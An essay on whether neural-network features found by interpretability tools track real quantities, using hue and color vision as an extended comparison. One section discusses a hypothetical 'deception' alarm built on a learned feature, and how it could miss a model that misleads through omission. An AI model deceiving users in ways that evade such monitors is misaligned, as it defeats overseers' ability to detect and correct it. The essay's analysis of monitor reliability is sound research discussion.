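# Should Interpretability Expect Model Features to Track Real-World Quantities?

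## What interpretability researchers mean by a feature

In neural network research, a *feature* is a unit in a description of what a network represents. The term is used mainly in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behavior from its internal computations. Researchers in that field usually name each feature after something in the world, such as a curve, a dog's head, the Golden Gate Bridge or deception. A feature could be useful for a network's task without matching anything outside the network, although these names make features sound like measurements of external quantities. Similarly, hue is a basic dimension of human perception, but no single physical variable matches it, and philosophers still dispute whether colors belong to objects at all.

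### Activations and directions

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its *activations*, one for each *neuron* in the layer. Activations change with the input, while the weights that connect one layer to the next stay fixed once training ends. A layer with $n$ neurons turns each input into a vector $h$ with $n$ entries, which is a point in an $n$-dimensional *activation space*.

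A *direction* in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. For a direction $\phi$ of length one, the product $\phi \cdot h$ measures how far the activations extend along it, so researchers can read a value from a direction just as they can from a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and that they correspond to directions. It would be convenient if each feature corresponded to a single neuron, and some neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier they studied, do respond to curves of one orientation and little else. But another neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When researchers generated images to excite this neuron strongly, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a quality that cats and cars share. Neurons that respond to several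 unrelated things are called *polysemantic*.

One explanation is that the network has more features than neurons. In $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction and accept some interference between them, which is called *superposition*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in a small network trained to compress five input features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, it kept four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners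 of a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighboring corners are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, a reading along either neighbor's direction gives about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) even though the neighboring feature is absent. Readings along the two far corners' directions give about −0.81, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes them. The remaining interference of 0.31 does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together.

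Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. They also treat the idea that features are straight directions as an approximation that holds in some settings. In others, a feature may be a *manifold*, a smooth curve or surface in activation space along which a quantity varies.

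### Sparse autoencoders, probes and interventions

If a layer packs many features into few neurons, reading the neurons one at a time will not separate them. A common tool for the job is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active entries in a large list of directions:

$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Here the $d_i$ are the learned directions, $m$ is usually several times $n$, and the $z_i$ are the amounts of each direction that the SAE assigns to this particular input. Training adjusts both the directions and the way the SAE computes the amounts, so as to minimize

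$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

averaged over a very large number of activations. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty on the weights in the sum (the $z_i$, which have nothing to do with the network's own weights), and it pushes most of them to zero, with $\lambda$ setting how hard. Researchers typically hold each $d_i$ at length one, since otherwise training could dodge the penalty by making the amounts tiny and the directions long. Afterwards a person or another model looks at the inputs on which a given $z_i$ is largest and proposes a name for it.

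Researchers name the features after the SAE has been trained. The training objective depends only on activations, not on concepts such as dogs or deception, or even on the original network's output. SAEs that start from different random values also do not always learn the same directions.

A *probe* is a simple model, often linear, that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. A probe can show that the information is present, but researchers need an *intervention* to show that the network's behavior depends on it. In an intervention, they change the activations and observe how the output changes.

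### Vehicle and content

So far "feature" has meant something inside the network. It often means something outside. Olah and colleagues wrote that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", which are groups of neurons, but they also described neurons that recognize "dog related features, including heads", and a dog's head is part of a dog. Elhage and colleagues lean the other way. In their ideal image classifier each neuron would fire only for "a specific visual feature, such as the color red", a property of the picture. Yet curve detectors, which are neurons, count as a feature for them too. (Red is a more awkward example than it looks, given the dispute over whether objects have colors.)

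The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collected these passages and proposed a remedy from the philosophy of cognitive science, which is to distinguish a representation's *vehicle* from its *content*. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that represents something, such as a neuron, a direction or a manifold. The content is what it represents, such as a curve in an image. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content.

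Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the distinction between vehicle and content separates two lines of research that are easily confused when one word covers both. One concerns content, such as whether a language model represents causal facts about real things or only how words are distributed in text, and the other concerns vehicles, such as whether the model uses single neurons or oblique directions. An SAE supplies candidate vehicles, and the label someone attaches to one is a hypothesis about its content. A clean, sparse, well-behaved vehicle is not by itself evidence that the label is right.

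A reader who replied to the essay thought another ambiguity was harder to keep straight, namely whether "feature" means a unit that researchers find through the local statistics of activations or one they find through its effect on the whole computation. This is a fair worry about SAEs in particular, because their standard training objective covers only the statistics.

Even researchers who use "feature" only for vehicles disagree about which vehicles count. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks that produce a particular behavior), and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word only for a unit in the SAE's own layer, which is not part of the original network.

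### Attempts at a definition

Elhage and colleagues tried several definitions and were not fully satisfied with any. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If a feature has to be a property that humans understand, the definition excludes anything not yet discovered, such as an unknown chemical structure that AlphaFold might use to predict the shapes of proteins. They loosely settled on defining features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular, and nobody can check it directly for a property that current networks represent only in neurons shared with other properties.

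In practice the field gets by with three working definitions, and people often slide between them.

The most ambitious definition treats features as the computational primitives of the algorithm a network implements. Finding them would be like decompiling software, where an engineer recovers a program's variables from machine code. But a network may not implement any single clean algorithm, and even when it does, the primitives can be hard to identify. For example, researchers who studied small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) first described one layer as multiplying sines and cosines, then as multiplying them using piecewise linear approximations, and finally as approximating a trigonometric integral.

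Under a more modest definition, which fits most everyday use, a feature is a salient property of the input that the model represents, and changing that representation changes the model's behavior in a sensible way. Barez and colleagues give nearly the same definition but apply the term to the representation rather than the property. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of some concept and causally affects it.

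Finally, in much theoretical work, researchers choose the features in advance. Elhage and colleagues generated the five features in their pentagon as the network's input, so they did not have to discover them.

The choice between these definitions changes what counts as a result. Suppose a network names the objects in pictures of red cups, red plates, blue cups and blue plates, and its activations vary along two perpendicular directions, one for color and one for shape. Two features can reconstruct these activations perfectly, and so can four, one per kind of object, each pointing along a diagonal. For any picture, the two-feature description needs two amounts of size 1, for a total penalty of 2, while the four-feature description needs a single amount of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. SAE training will therefore tend towards the four features. A "red cup" direction found this way would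 predict red cups, and pushing the activations along it would probably make the network say "red cup", so it would meet the everyday definition. But it would not be a primitive of the algorithm if the later layers read color and shape separately.

### Tracking, and the possibility of error

Under the everyday definition, a feature must be predictive and have a causal effect. An instrument must meet the stricter standard of *tracking* a quantity. A vehicle tracks a quantity if it varies with that quantity and stays the same when only other things change. The network must also use the vehicle because it varies in this way.

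**Covariation** is the easiest of these conditions to measure. Researchers usually use mutual information, $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about a property $Z$ and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty left once the activations $h$ are known. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* builds on the fact that a probe's average cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so a successful probe puts a lower bound on the mutual information. For example, if $Z$ has two equally likely values, $H(Z)$ is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits proves that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about $Z$.

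Covariation is also easy to find. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, observes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody would say that the map represents ink. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a proof that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and target properties grows as models scale.

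Checking for **invariance** rules out some of these false matches. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internal state that means "there is a cat" whatever the angle of view, and whether an animal sees, feels or hears the cat. Similarly, the reading along a direction labeled "dog" should hold steady when the lawn behind a dog is removed, and drop when only the dog is removed.

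**Use** is another separate matter. A rat in a maze may have a brain state that carries detailed, easily decoded information about the texture of the walls but has no effect on where the rat goes. Harding's test for use is to intervene on the activations to reduce the information they carry about the property, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether performance on the task suffers. Leaving everything else unchanged is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties, and an edit aimed at one can easily damage another. The use must also suit the content. Someone could use Yetman's map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk, but in that use the map would not represent milk or Toronto.

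Harding adds that a representation must be able to be wrong, a requirement that philosophers widely endorse. Suppose BERT, an early language model, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This explains the error only if a model can incorrectly represent a noun as a verb. Some philosophers also hold that correct representation has to explain successful behavior. Yetman replies that robust behavior is enough, since a walker who consistently misaligns the map with the compass still has a map, even though he reliably gets lost.

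It is hard to say what makes a representation wrong. Suppose a unit fires at dogs and also at foxes seen in fog. It might represent dogs and misrepresent the foxes, or it might represent dogs-or-foggy-foxes and be right every time. Covariation can't show that it represents dogs, because the longer description fits the unit's behavior better. The same reasoning could explain away any error. This is the *disjunction problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits its best-known form to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, with the example of a mental symbol that might mean "dog" or "dog-or-blow-to-the-head". Color raises the problem acutely, because physically different lights, called *metamers*, can produce the same response in the eye.

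Landau and Keren favor looking at the state's function, meaning what evolution or learning shaped it to do and what the rest of the system does with it. If training penalized the network for answering "dog" to pictures of foxes, and later layers use the unit to produce that answer, then the unit's response to the foggy fox is a mistake. Baker and colleagues treat people's tendency to see faces in electrical outlets in the same way. A brain area that responds to both faces and outlets carries information about whether a face or an outlet is present, but if its task is to find other humans, its responses to outlets count as errors.

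This seems right as far as it goes, but it can still be hard to say what the task is. An image classifier's labels settle most cases. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then tune it under a different objective, and it may go on to do tasks that no one trained it for. Harding stipulates the task, so the content of a representation is always relative to a task that the researcher has picked. This limits what the account can support about what a model represents in general.

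### Three readings, and a deception alarm

On the *detector reading*, features stand for properties that exist in the world or the input independently of the network. *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of curve neurons in vision models, asked early on whether networks consist of "features tracking articulable properties of images". On the *construction reading*, features are dimensions that the network builds because they help its task, whether or not any external quantity matches them. On the *skeptical reading*, many reported features fit neither description, because the analysis method produces them or they have no definite content.

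The choice matters to anyone who wants to use features for safety. Suppose a developer finds a direction that is strongly active in transcripts where a model deceives its user, labels it "deception", and sets an alarm to go off whenever its activation rises. If the direction tracks deception, the alarm should also work on kinds of deception the developer never tested. If it is a dimension the model learned for predicting text, it may also be active for fiction, jokes and role play, all of which, as Williams and colleagues note, can involve false statements without any lie. It could also stay inactive when a model misleads someone by making only true statements and leaving things out. And if the direction is mostly a product of the SAE or of the chosen transcripts, there is little reason to expect the alarm to work on new transcripts.

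Several groups trained probes to read from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and one described the result as extracting the model's "internal belief". Williams and colleagues recount how the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found problems with how the probes generalized to new data, and objected that nobody had shown that the model used the information. Later researchers responded by building new datasets and adding interventions. A deception alarm would face the same objections with more at stake, because it works only if its feature tracks deception, and a good score on the developer's own transcripts shows only that the feature covaries with deception.

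## How color vision builds hue from three signals

It is unclear whether hue tracks something in the world, although people match, sort and name hues consistently enough to suggest that it does. The eye discards most of the information in light before the brain receives any of it, and nobody has clearly identified a stage of brain processing that represents hue the way people describe it.

### From a spectrum to three numbers

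A light's *spectrum* is the amount of energy it has at each wavelength. Visible wavelengths run from about 400 to 700 nanometers. A surface's *reflectance* is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. The spectrum of the light that travels from a surface to the eye is therefore the spectrum of the illumination multiplied by the reflectance at each wavelength.

In ordinary daylight, human color vision depends on three types of cell in the retina, the L, M and S cones, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. Morimoto (2024), in *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception*, gives their responses as

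$$l = \int L(\lambda)\, I(\lambda)\, R(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$
$$m = \int M(\lambda)\, I(\lambda)\, R(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$
$$s = \int S(\lambda)\, I(\lambda)\, R(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

Here $I(\lambda)$ is the illumination at wavelength $\lambda$, $R(\lambda)$ is the reflectance, and $L(\lambda)$, $M(\lambda)$ and $S(\lambda)$ are the sensitivities of the cones. Each integral adds up contributions from the whole spectrum into a single number, so a cone's response doesn't show which wavelengths produced it. Webster explains in *Color Vision* that a dim light at a wavelength to which a cone is sensitive can produce the same response as an intense light at a wavelength to which it is less sensitive. A single type of cone can't distinguish colors, so color vision has to compare the responses of different types.

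Even with three types, very different spectra can produce identical responses. Suppose there were only four wavelengths, numbered from shortest to longest, with these invented sensitivities and spectra:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| M sensitivity | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| S sensitivity | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectrum A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Spectrum B | 11 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

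For spectrum A, the L response is 10 + 20 + 10 = 40, the M response is 20 + 10 = 30, and the S response is 20 + 10 = 30. For spectrum B, the L response is 8 + 28 + 4 = 40, the M response is 16 + 14 = 30, and the S response is 22 + 8 = 30. The two lights are metamers, and later stages of the visual system cannot distinguish them because they receive the same three responses for both.

That difference is (1, −2, 4, −6), and its effects on each type of cone cancel out. Adding any multiple of it to spectrum A gives another metamer, as long as no wavelength ends up with negative energy. With four wavelengths and three types of cone, there is one independent way to change a spectrum without changing the cone responses. A spectrum measured every 10 nanometers from 400 to 700 has 31 values, so there are 28 such ways to change it.

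Two surfaces that match under one light can differ under another. Suppose spectra A and B come from two surfaces under an even illumination of 20 units at every wavelength. Surface A reflects 50 percent of the light at every wavelength, while surface B reflects 55, 40, 70 and 20 percent at the four wavelengths. If the illumination at wavelength 4 doubles, the L response rises to 50 for surface A but only to 44 for surface B, so the surfaces no longer match.

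The number of dimensions in color vision depends on the observer. In many species of monkey from Central and South America, males have two types of cone while many females have three. Webster describes behavioral tests in which these females distinguished colors that the males could not. When researchers introduced a gene for a third light-sensitive pigment into the eyes of adult males, the monkeys gained the missing dimension over several months, even though their brains had developed without that signal.

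Cone responses predict when two lights will look the same under the same conditions, but not what the lights will look like. Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2018) point out that scientists can calculate the cone responses for every pixel in an image of a banana but cannot yet use them to predict what color the banana will appear.

### Cone-opponent axes and the hue circle

The sensitivities of the L and M cones overlap heavily, so their responses rise and fall together as a scene gets brighter or darker. The difference between the responses is much smaller but is more informative about the spectrum. Cells in the retina and early visual pathway recode the three cone responses into a light-dark signal and two comparisons, called the cone-opponent axes. One sets L against M, and the other sets S against L and M together.

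Experiments that John Krauskopf and colleagues ran in the 1980s provide good evidence for these three signals. People watched a light flicker between two colors until they became less sensitive to that change, and the researchers then measured how well they could detect other changes. The loss of sensitivity was selective for three directions: light-dark, L against M, and S against L and M. Later recordings from the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex, showed that its cells combine cone signals in the same ways.

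The recoding also suits the signals that the cones receive. In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) simulated cone responses to 503 images and looked for the uncorrelated directions along which the responses varied most. They found one light-dark direction and two that closely resembled the cone-opponent axes. The light-dark direction had more than ten times the variance of either other direction. The recoding reorganizes the information in the cone responses but can't recover what the cones lost, so metamers still match.

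The two cone-opponent axes form a plane, with gray at the center. Hue corresponds roughly to the angle around the center, and saturation, or how vivid a color is, to the distance from it. This explains how hue can form a closed circle although wavelength runs along a line. Violet is at one end of the visible spectrum and red is at the other, and purples made by mixing short and long wavelengths join them.

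No single wavelength produces these purples. In the four-wavelength example, equal amounts of wavelengths 1 and 4 excite the S and L cones without exciting the M cones. Only wavelength 2 excites both S and L on its own, and it excites M more than either. The circle's horizontal axis is L minus M and its vertical axis is S minus the average of L and M, with the cone responses scaled so that an even spectrum is neutral. Wavelengths 1 to 4 lie at about 90, 197, 292 and 333 degrees on this circle, and the mixture lies at about 65 degrees, in the gap between wavelength 4 and wavelength 1.

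*Spaces in the Brain* claims that the experienced color circle has no counterpart in sensory physiology. This is true of the cones, whose three responses fill a cube, but it seems too strong for the stages after them, because hues can already be arranged in a circle by their angles in the cone-opponent plane. However, the plane gives no obvious reason for people to pick out four points on the circle as special.

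### Unique hues

Most English speakers describe orange as a reddish yellow and purple as a reddish blue, but they can find a yellow that looks neither reddish nor greenish. Red, green, blue and yellow can all look unmixed in this way, and are called the unique hues. They also seem to form opposite pairs. A color can look both reddish and yellowish, but under ordinary conditions nothing looks both reddish and greenish, or both bluish and yellowish.

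In the late nineteenth century, the physiologist Ewald Hering proposed that the visual system has a red-green process, a blue-yellow process and a light-dark process. On this theory, a hue looks unique when only one of the two color processes is active, and opposite hues exclude each other because a process can't respond in both directions at once.

Hering's theory competed with that of Thomas Young and Hermann von Helmholtz, which started from three types of receptor. In 1957, the psychologists Hurvich and Jameson noted that most researchers had long preferred the three-receptor theory because it was simple and easy to test quantitatively. They helped revive Hering's theory by making it quantitative too, using a method called hue cancellation. For example, an observer looks at an orange light and adds green light until the result looks neither reddish nor greenish. The amount of green needed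 measures how much red the orange contained. People find the task easy and largely agree on the results for red and green.

Physiologists found cells that some wavelengths excited and others inhibited. The axes of these cells do not line up with Hering's processes, although it was natural to identify the two. According to *The Verriest Lecture* (Webster, 2020), the axis that compares S with L and M runs from purple to yellow-green, and the axis that compares L with M runs from red to blue-green. Unique blue and unique yellow lie roughly midway between the axes, and only unique red lies close to one. Many researchers nevertheless call the axes "blue-yellow" and "red-green", which is convenient but misleading. When people judge the proportions of the unique hues in each color, they describe one end of the S axis as about equally red and blue and the other as about equally yellow and green,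 so "red-green" would describe that axis as well as "blue-yellow" does.

The shortest visible wavelengths show the same mismatch. They look violet, which is blue with a slight red tinge. A red-green process could produce this appearance only if the S cones added to its red side. But the cells that compare L with M receive little input from S cones, and based on their responses, these wavelengths should look greenish. Red and green also aren't complementary, since they don't mix to make gray. The complement of red is closer to cyan, and the complement of green is a reddish purple.

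People also differ in where they place the unique hues. One person's best example of orange can be close to another's yellow or red. Webster reports that people's choices of unique blue and unique yellow are uncorrelated, though one should help predict the other if the differences came from variation in two opponent processes. In one study, 26 people judged the amounts of red or green and of blue or yellow in 36 colors. Their judgments differed along seven or eight statistical factors, each affecting only a narrow range of hues. None of the factors had the pattern expected of an opponent process, even though participants had to describe the colors in opponent terms.

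Differences in the eye explain little of this variation. People with normal color vision have about two L cones for every M cone on average, but individual ratios range from less than 0.5 to more than 16. The ratio barely affects which light they call unique yellow. The lens yellows with age and blocks more short-wavelength light, yet the unique hues stay fairly stable over a lifetime.

Hue can stay constant even when the balance of cone responses changes. Yoko Mizokami and colleagues asked people to match the hues of lights with narrow and broad spectra. The eye filters these spectra differently, so lights with the same peak wavelength can produce different cone balances. The lights people matched had roughly the same peak, although the agreement was poor at longer wavelengths. If a fixed cone balance determined hue, the peaks would have had to differ. At least in this case, hue followed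 a property of the light more closely than the balance of cone responses.

### The search for a neural basis

Hering could still be right even though the unique hues do not match the cone-opponent axes, because the brain could recombine the early signals into red-green and blue-yellow processes later. Researchers have looked for neurons that do this, but Belsten and colleagues describe the results as "largely inconclusive".

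In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most visual signals, cells prefer a wide range of directions in color space instead of clustering around two axes. Cleo Stoughton and Bevil Conway reported in 2008 that the preferences of cells farther along, in the inferotemporal cortex, clustered around the unique hues. The vision scientist John Mollon objected that the stimuli also differed in saturation, which may have produced the clusters. Belsten and colleagues make an exception for an experiment by Lewis Forder and colleagues, who recorded electrical activity from people's scalps and found that one component peaked slightly earlier for unique hues than for others. But Forder and colleagues acknowledged that color-naming conventions could explain the difference.

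The relevant cells may also be in the retina but too few to have attracted much attention. Hue judgments suggest that the visual system compares M with L and S together, and L with M and S together. *Cone-Opponent Ganglion Cells in the Primate Fovea Tuned to Non-Cardinal Color Directions* reports primate retinal cells whose preferred colors lie off the usual cone-opponent axes. These cells are plausible candidates, but their tuning does not show that the brain uses them to produce hue.

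In *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026) first found each person's own unique hues, since these differ between observers. Ten people then viewed these hues and four intermediate ones in a brain scanner while judging how much red, yellow, green or blue each contained. In and around brain area hV4, similar hues produced similar patterns of activity whichever color people were judging. Patterns resembling Hering's scheme appeared only in frontal and parietal areas and depended on the task. Those areas did not respond selectively to color when people viewed it passively. The patterns there look more like activity involved in judging redness than like a built-in redness signal.

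The brain may have no special neurons for pure hues such as red. It represents the orientation of a line through many cells that prefer different angles, and it may represent hue in a similar way. Pure red would then activate many cells to different degrees, just as orange does. Gray is a better candidate for a special neural state, because the light that looks gray to an observer is close to the light that leaves no colored afterimage.

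### The dispute over Hering's theory

If the unique hues reflect the basic wiring of human vision, they should be special even to people who have no separate words for them. Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022), in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, tested this with the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon whose language has no consistent term for yellow. They showed 58 Tsimane' speakers and 21 English speakers red, orange, yellow, brown and green chips, and asked each person to pick the one that was neither red nor green. The English speakers consistently chose yellows, while the Tsimane' speakers' choices varied much more. Tsimane' speakers who also spoke Spanish and had a word for yellow did no better.

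This is evidence against Hering's theory, but it isn't decisive. The Tsimane' speakers also agreed less about the best example of green, with 42 percent choosing the most popular chip, compared with 90 percent of English speakers. So some of the scatter might come from a broader idea of green. That explanation works less well for red, since 96 percent of the Tsimane' speakers chose the same best red, compared with 71 percent of the English speakers.

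In 2023 the same researchers reviewed the wider evidence and rejected both halves of Hering's theory. They argued that people don't need his particular set of hues to describe colors and that the brain has no innate mechanisms corresponding to them. They proposed that the cone-opponent signals encode color efficiently in an eye that also has to resolve fine spatial detail, while color categories arise later and depend on what people use color for. *Some Further Developments on a Neurobiologically-based Model for Color Sensations in Humans* (2025) also calls Hering's theory "fundamentally wrong", partly because its supporters used opponent pairs to explain effects that depend on complementary colors.

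Other researchers still think the unique hues need explaining. Ambati and colleagues describe the behavioral evidence as abundantly consistent with Hering, even though nobody has found the hard-wired processes in the cortex. Belsten and colleagues argue that the unique hues reflect the statistics of color in natural scenes, which could make them special even if no neuron is devoted to each one. The evidence for dedicated opponent processes is considerably weaker than the evidence that many people find these four hues unmixed.

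### Color constancy

Apparent color is surprisingly stable when the light changes, a property called *color constancy*. This suggests that hue does not depend mainly on the observer. In Morimoto's example, a surface that looks purple under white light produces L, M and S responses of 1.00, 0.79 and 0.72 under an orange light, and 0.49, 0.48 and 1.00 under a bluish one. The cone with the largest response changes from L to S, yet people would normally see the surface as having much the same color.

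It is difficult to explain because each cone response mixes illumination with reflectance. The same three numbers could come from a white surface under orange light or an orange surface under white light. One way to separate them is to estimate how a white surface would look under each light and rescale the responses accordingly. For the L cones, the correction is

$$l' = l \times \frac{l_{w1}}{l_{w2}}$$

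where $l$ is the response under the new light, $l_{w1}$ and $l_{w2}$ are the responses to a white surface under the old and new lights, and $l'$ is the corrected response. The M and S cones have corresponding corrections.

In the four-wavelength example, the L response to a white surface rises from 80 to 100 when the illumination at wavelength 4 doubles, so the correction multiplies L responses by 0.8. This returns surface A's response from 50 to its original 40, but it changes surface B's from 44 to 35.2. No such rescaling can work for every possible surface. It works well for most real ones because their reflectances and the spectra of natural light tend to change smoothly with wavelength. When Morimoto compared cone responses to 1,576 natural objects and paint samples under a warm and a cool natural light, the correction removed nearly all of the change.

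The visual system still has to estimate the color of the light. It could assume that the brightest surface is white, or that the colors in a scene average to gray. The gray assumption works when a scene contains a good mix of colors, but in a mostly green scene the visual system would mistake some of the green for the color of the light and overcorrect. Familiar objects can also help, as can glossy highlights, which are almost the same color as the light.

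Measurements of color constancy vary with the task. Foster and Reeves (2022), in *Colour constancy failures expected in colourful environments*, give a typical level of about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, measured much higher constancy using real rooms and familiar belongings. They asked 16 people to bring objects whose colors they knew well, then had them choose matching chips from memory under daylight and four colored lights. A score of 100 percent meant choosing the same chip as in daylight, and 0 percent meant choosing a chip that sent the eye the same color signal as that chip had in daylight. The mean was 93.9 percent and the median 99.2 percent. The remaining errors were about as large as expected from people's memory for color.

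Color constancy can still fail for some surfaces. Foster and Reeves simulated changes in daylight across 50 outdoor scenes, allowing for the eye's adaptation to each light. In 60 percent of the scenes, they predicted a noticeable change in color over at least 5 percent of the surface area. Colorful surfaces, such as purple flowers, were the most likely to change.

Constancy suggests that vision recovers something about surfaces, not just about the light reaching the eye. Reflectance is the obvious candidate because it stays the same when the illumination changes, though philosophers disagree about whether this makes color a property of objects. Vision can't recover a full reflectance curve from three numbers, so surfaces with different curves can look identical, as A and B show. But such matches seem to be rare among real surfaces. Gegenfurtner and colleagues compared the chips that people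 had chosen in daylight with 11,302 measured surfaces, looking for pairs that would match under one of the experiment's lights and differ under another. They found an average of fewer than six such pairs per object, and none for eight of the 17 objects.

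## Whether colors are properties of objects

Many color scientists deny that tomatoes are red, although color constancy makes it natural to think that a tomato's redness belongs to its surface. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer called color "a psychological property of our visual experiences", and Galileo held that colors would vanish if there were no living creatures. In good light, a tomato appears to have a distinctive property that strawberries and cherries also appear to have. *Color realism and color science* (Byrne and Hilbert, 2003) separates the question of whether the tomato really has that property from the question of what the property is.

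Objects may look colored without being colored. Two lines of equal length can look unequal, so how things look does not settle how they are. If nothing is colored, color illusions are usual, which is odd but not incoherent. Studying how people use the word "red" won't settle whether objects are colored either. Byrne and Hilbert compare the word "food", which people apply to a synthetic cooking oil with no nutritional value but not to vitamin tablets. A biologist who wants to know what humans can digest can ignore how people use the word.

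### Two confusions

Byrne and Hilbert suspect that scientists often place color in the mind because they confuse the properties an experience represents with properties of the experience itself. Seeing a tomato is presumably a brain event that represents something as red without being red itself, just as the word "red" can be printed in black ink. Afterimages are a harder case, because someone who stares at a green patch and then at a white wall seems to see a red patch even though nothing on the wall is red. Byrne and Hilbert think that there is no red patch anywhere, including in the mind, and that the experience falsely represents one.

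People also confuse a property with the conditions for detecting it. A thermostat detects that a room is below 65°F only if someone has set its dial correctly, but the room's temperature does not depend on the dial. Similarly, nobody can perceive color without eyes and a brain, but it does not follow that color depends on them. An object looks brown only when something lighter is in view, and against a dark background the same object looks orange. The visual system may simply need the lighter surroundings to see the surface correctly, because it uses light from the whole scene to estimate the surface's reflectance. If so, the example does not show that brown is a relation between an object and its surroundings.

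These warnings rule out some bad arguments against the view that objects have colors, but they don't provide a good argument for it. In a commentary published with Byrne and Hilbert's article, the philosopher Erik Myin objected that scientists can define temperature without mentioning thermostats, whereas it is disputed whether anyone can define color without mentioning perceivers. In another commentary, C. L. Hardin, author of *Color for Philosophers*, asked which background shows a color chip as it really is. He thought the question was ill-conceived, since color technologists choose a background partly to suit their purposes.

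### Colors as types of reflectance

*Physicalism* is the view that colors are physical properties of objects. Byrne and Hilbert identify the color of an ordinary surface with a type of reflectance. They argue that a tomato's color must belong to the tomato, since the tomato is what looks red, and must help cause the experience of seeing red. Vision must also be able to recover the color from the responses of three types of cone. The color should stay the same when someone carries the tomato from a sunny garden into a kitchen, as reflectance does even though the spectrum of the reflected light changes.

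*Imprecise Color Constancy versus Color Realism* (2003) questions whether human vision can determine types of reflectance accurately enough to support the view that colors are types of reflectance. In *Color realism redux* (2003), Byrne and Hilbert reply that an estimate can be about reflectance and still be wrong. This seems fair, since people also misjudge distances.

A color can't be a single reflectance, because two purple objects usually have different ones. Even stimuli that match exactly in color can differ physically, and these are called metamers. Light at 577 nanometers looks pure yellow, and so does an equal mixture of light at 540 and 670 nanometers (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Color*). Byrne and Hilbert therefore identify each color with a set of reflectances, which is large for a broad color such as purple and smaller for an exact shade. On their view, two surfaces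 that are metamers really do share a shade.

Reflectance curves with very different shapes can belong to the same set, and Byrne and Hilbert concede that the sets are "quite uninteresting from the point of view of physics". They would be useful only to a science concerned with human perceivers. But Byrne and Hilbert deny that this makes colors subjective, because rubies and garnets would belong to the sets they do now even if humans had never evolved.

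Scott Huettel, Thomas Polger and Michael Riley responded with the example of the set of all things between two and three feet away from themselves. Everything in the set exists independently of them, but they change its membership by walking around. The comparison with color is not exact, because if human cones changed, people would group reflectances differently, but the set of reflectances they now call red would keep its members. Still, only facts about human eyes explain why anyone would group these reflectances together and call them red. A physicalist can accept this as long as only the choice of the property depends on humans, and not whether an object has it.

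The choice of illumination causes more trouble because it changes which surfaces match. In the earlier four-wavelength example, surfaces A and B match under an even light but not when the illumination at wavelength 4 doubles. A then matches a third surface, C, which reflects 55, 40, 70 and 35 percent of the light at the four wavelengths. Under the even light, A and C differ, with L responses of 40 and 43.

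Several commentators asked which lighting determines the real colors of objects. Byrne and Hilbert answer that vision represents two objects as having the same type of reflectance whenever they look exactly the same color, but they admit that they can't say which type any given experience represents. That would require a theory of how mental states get their content, and they find no existing theory convincing. They add that their rivals can't identify the represented properties either. This is true, but physicalists still can't identify the physical property that a particular shade is supposed to be.

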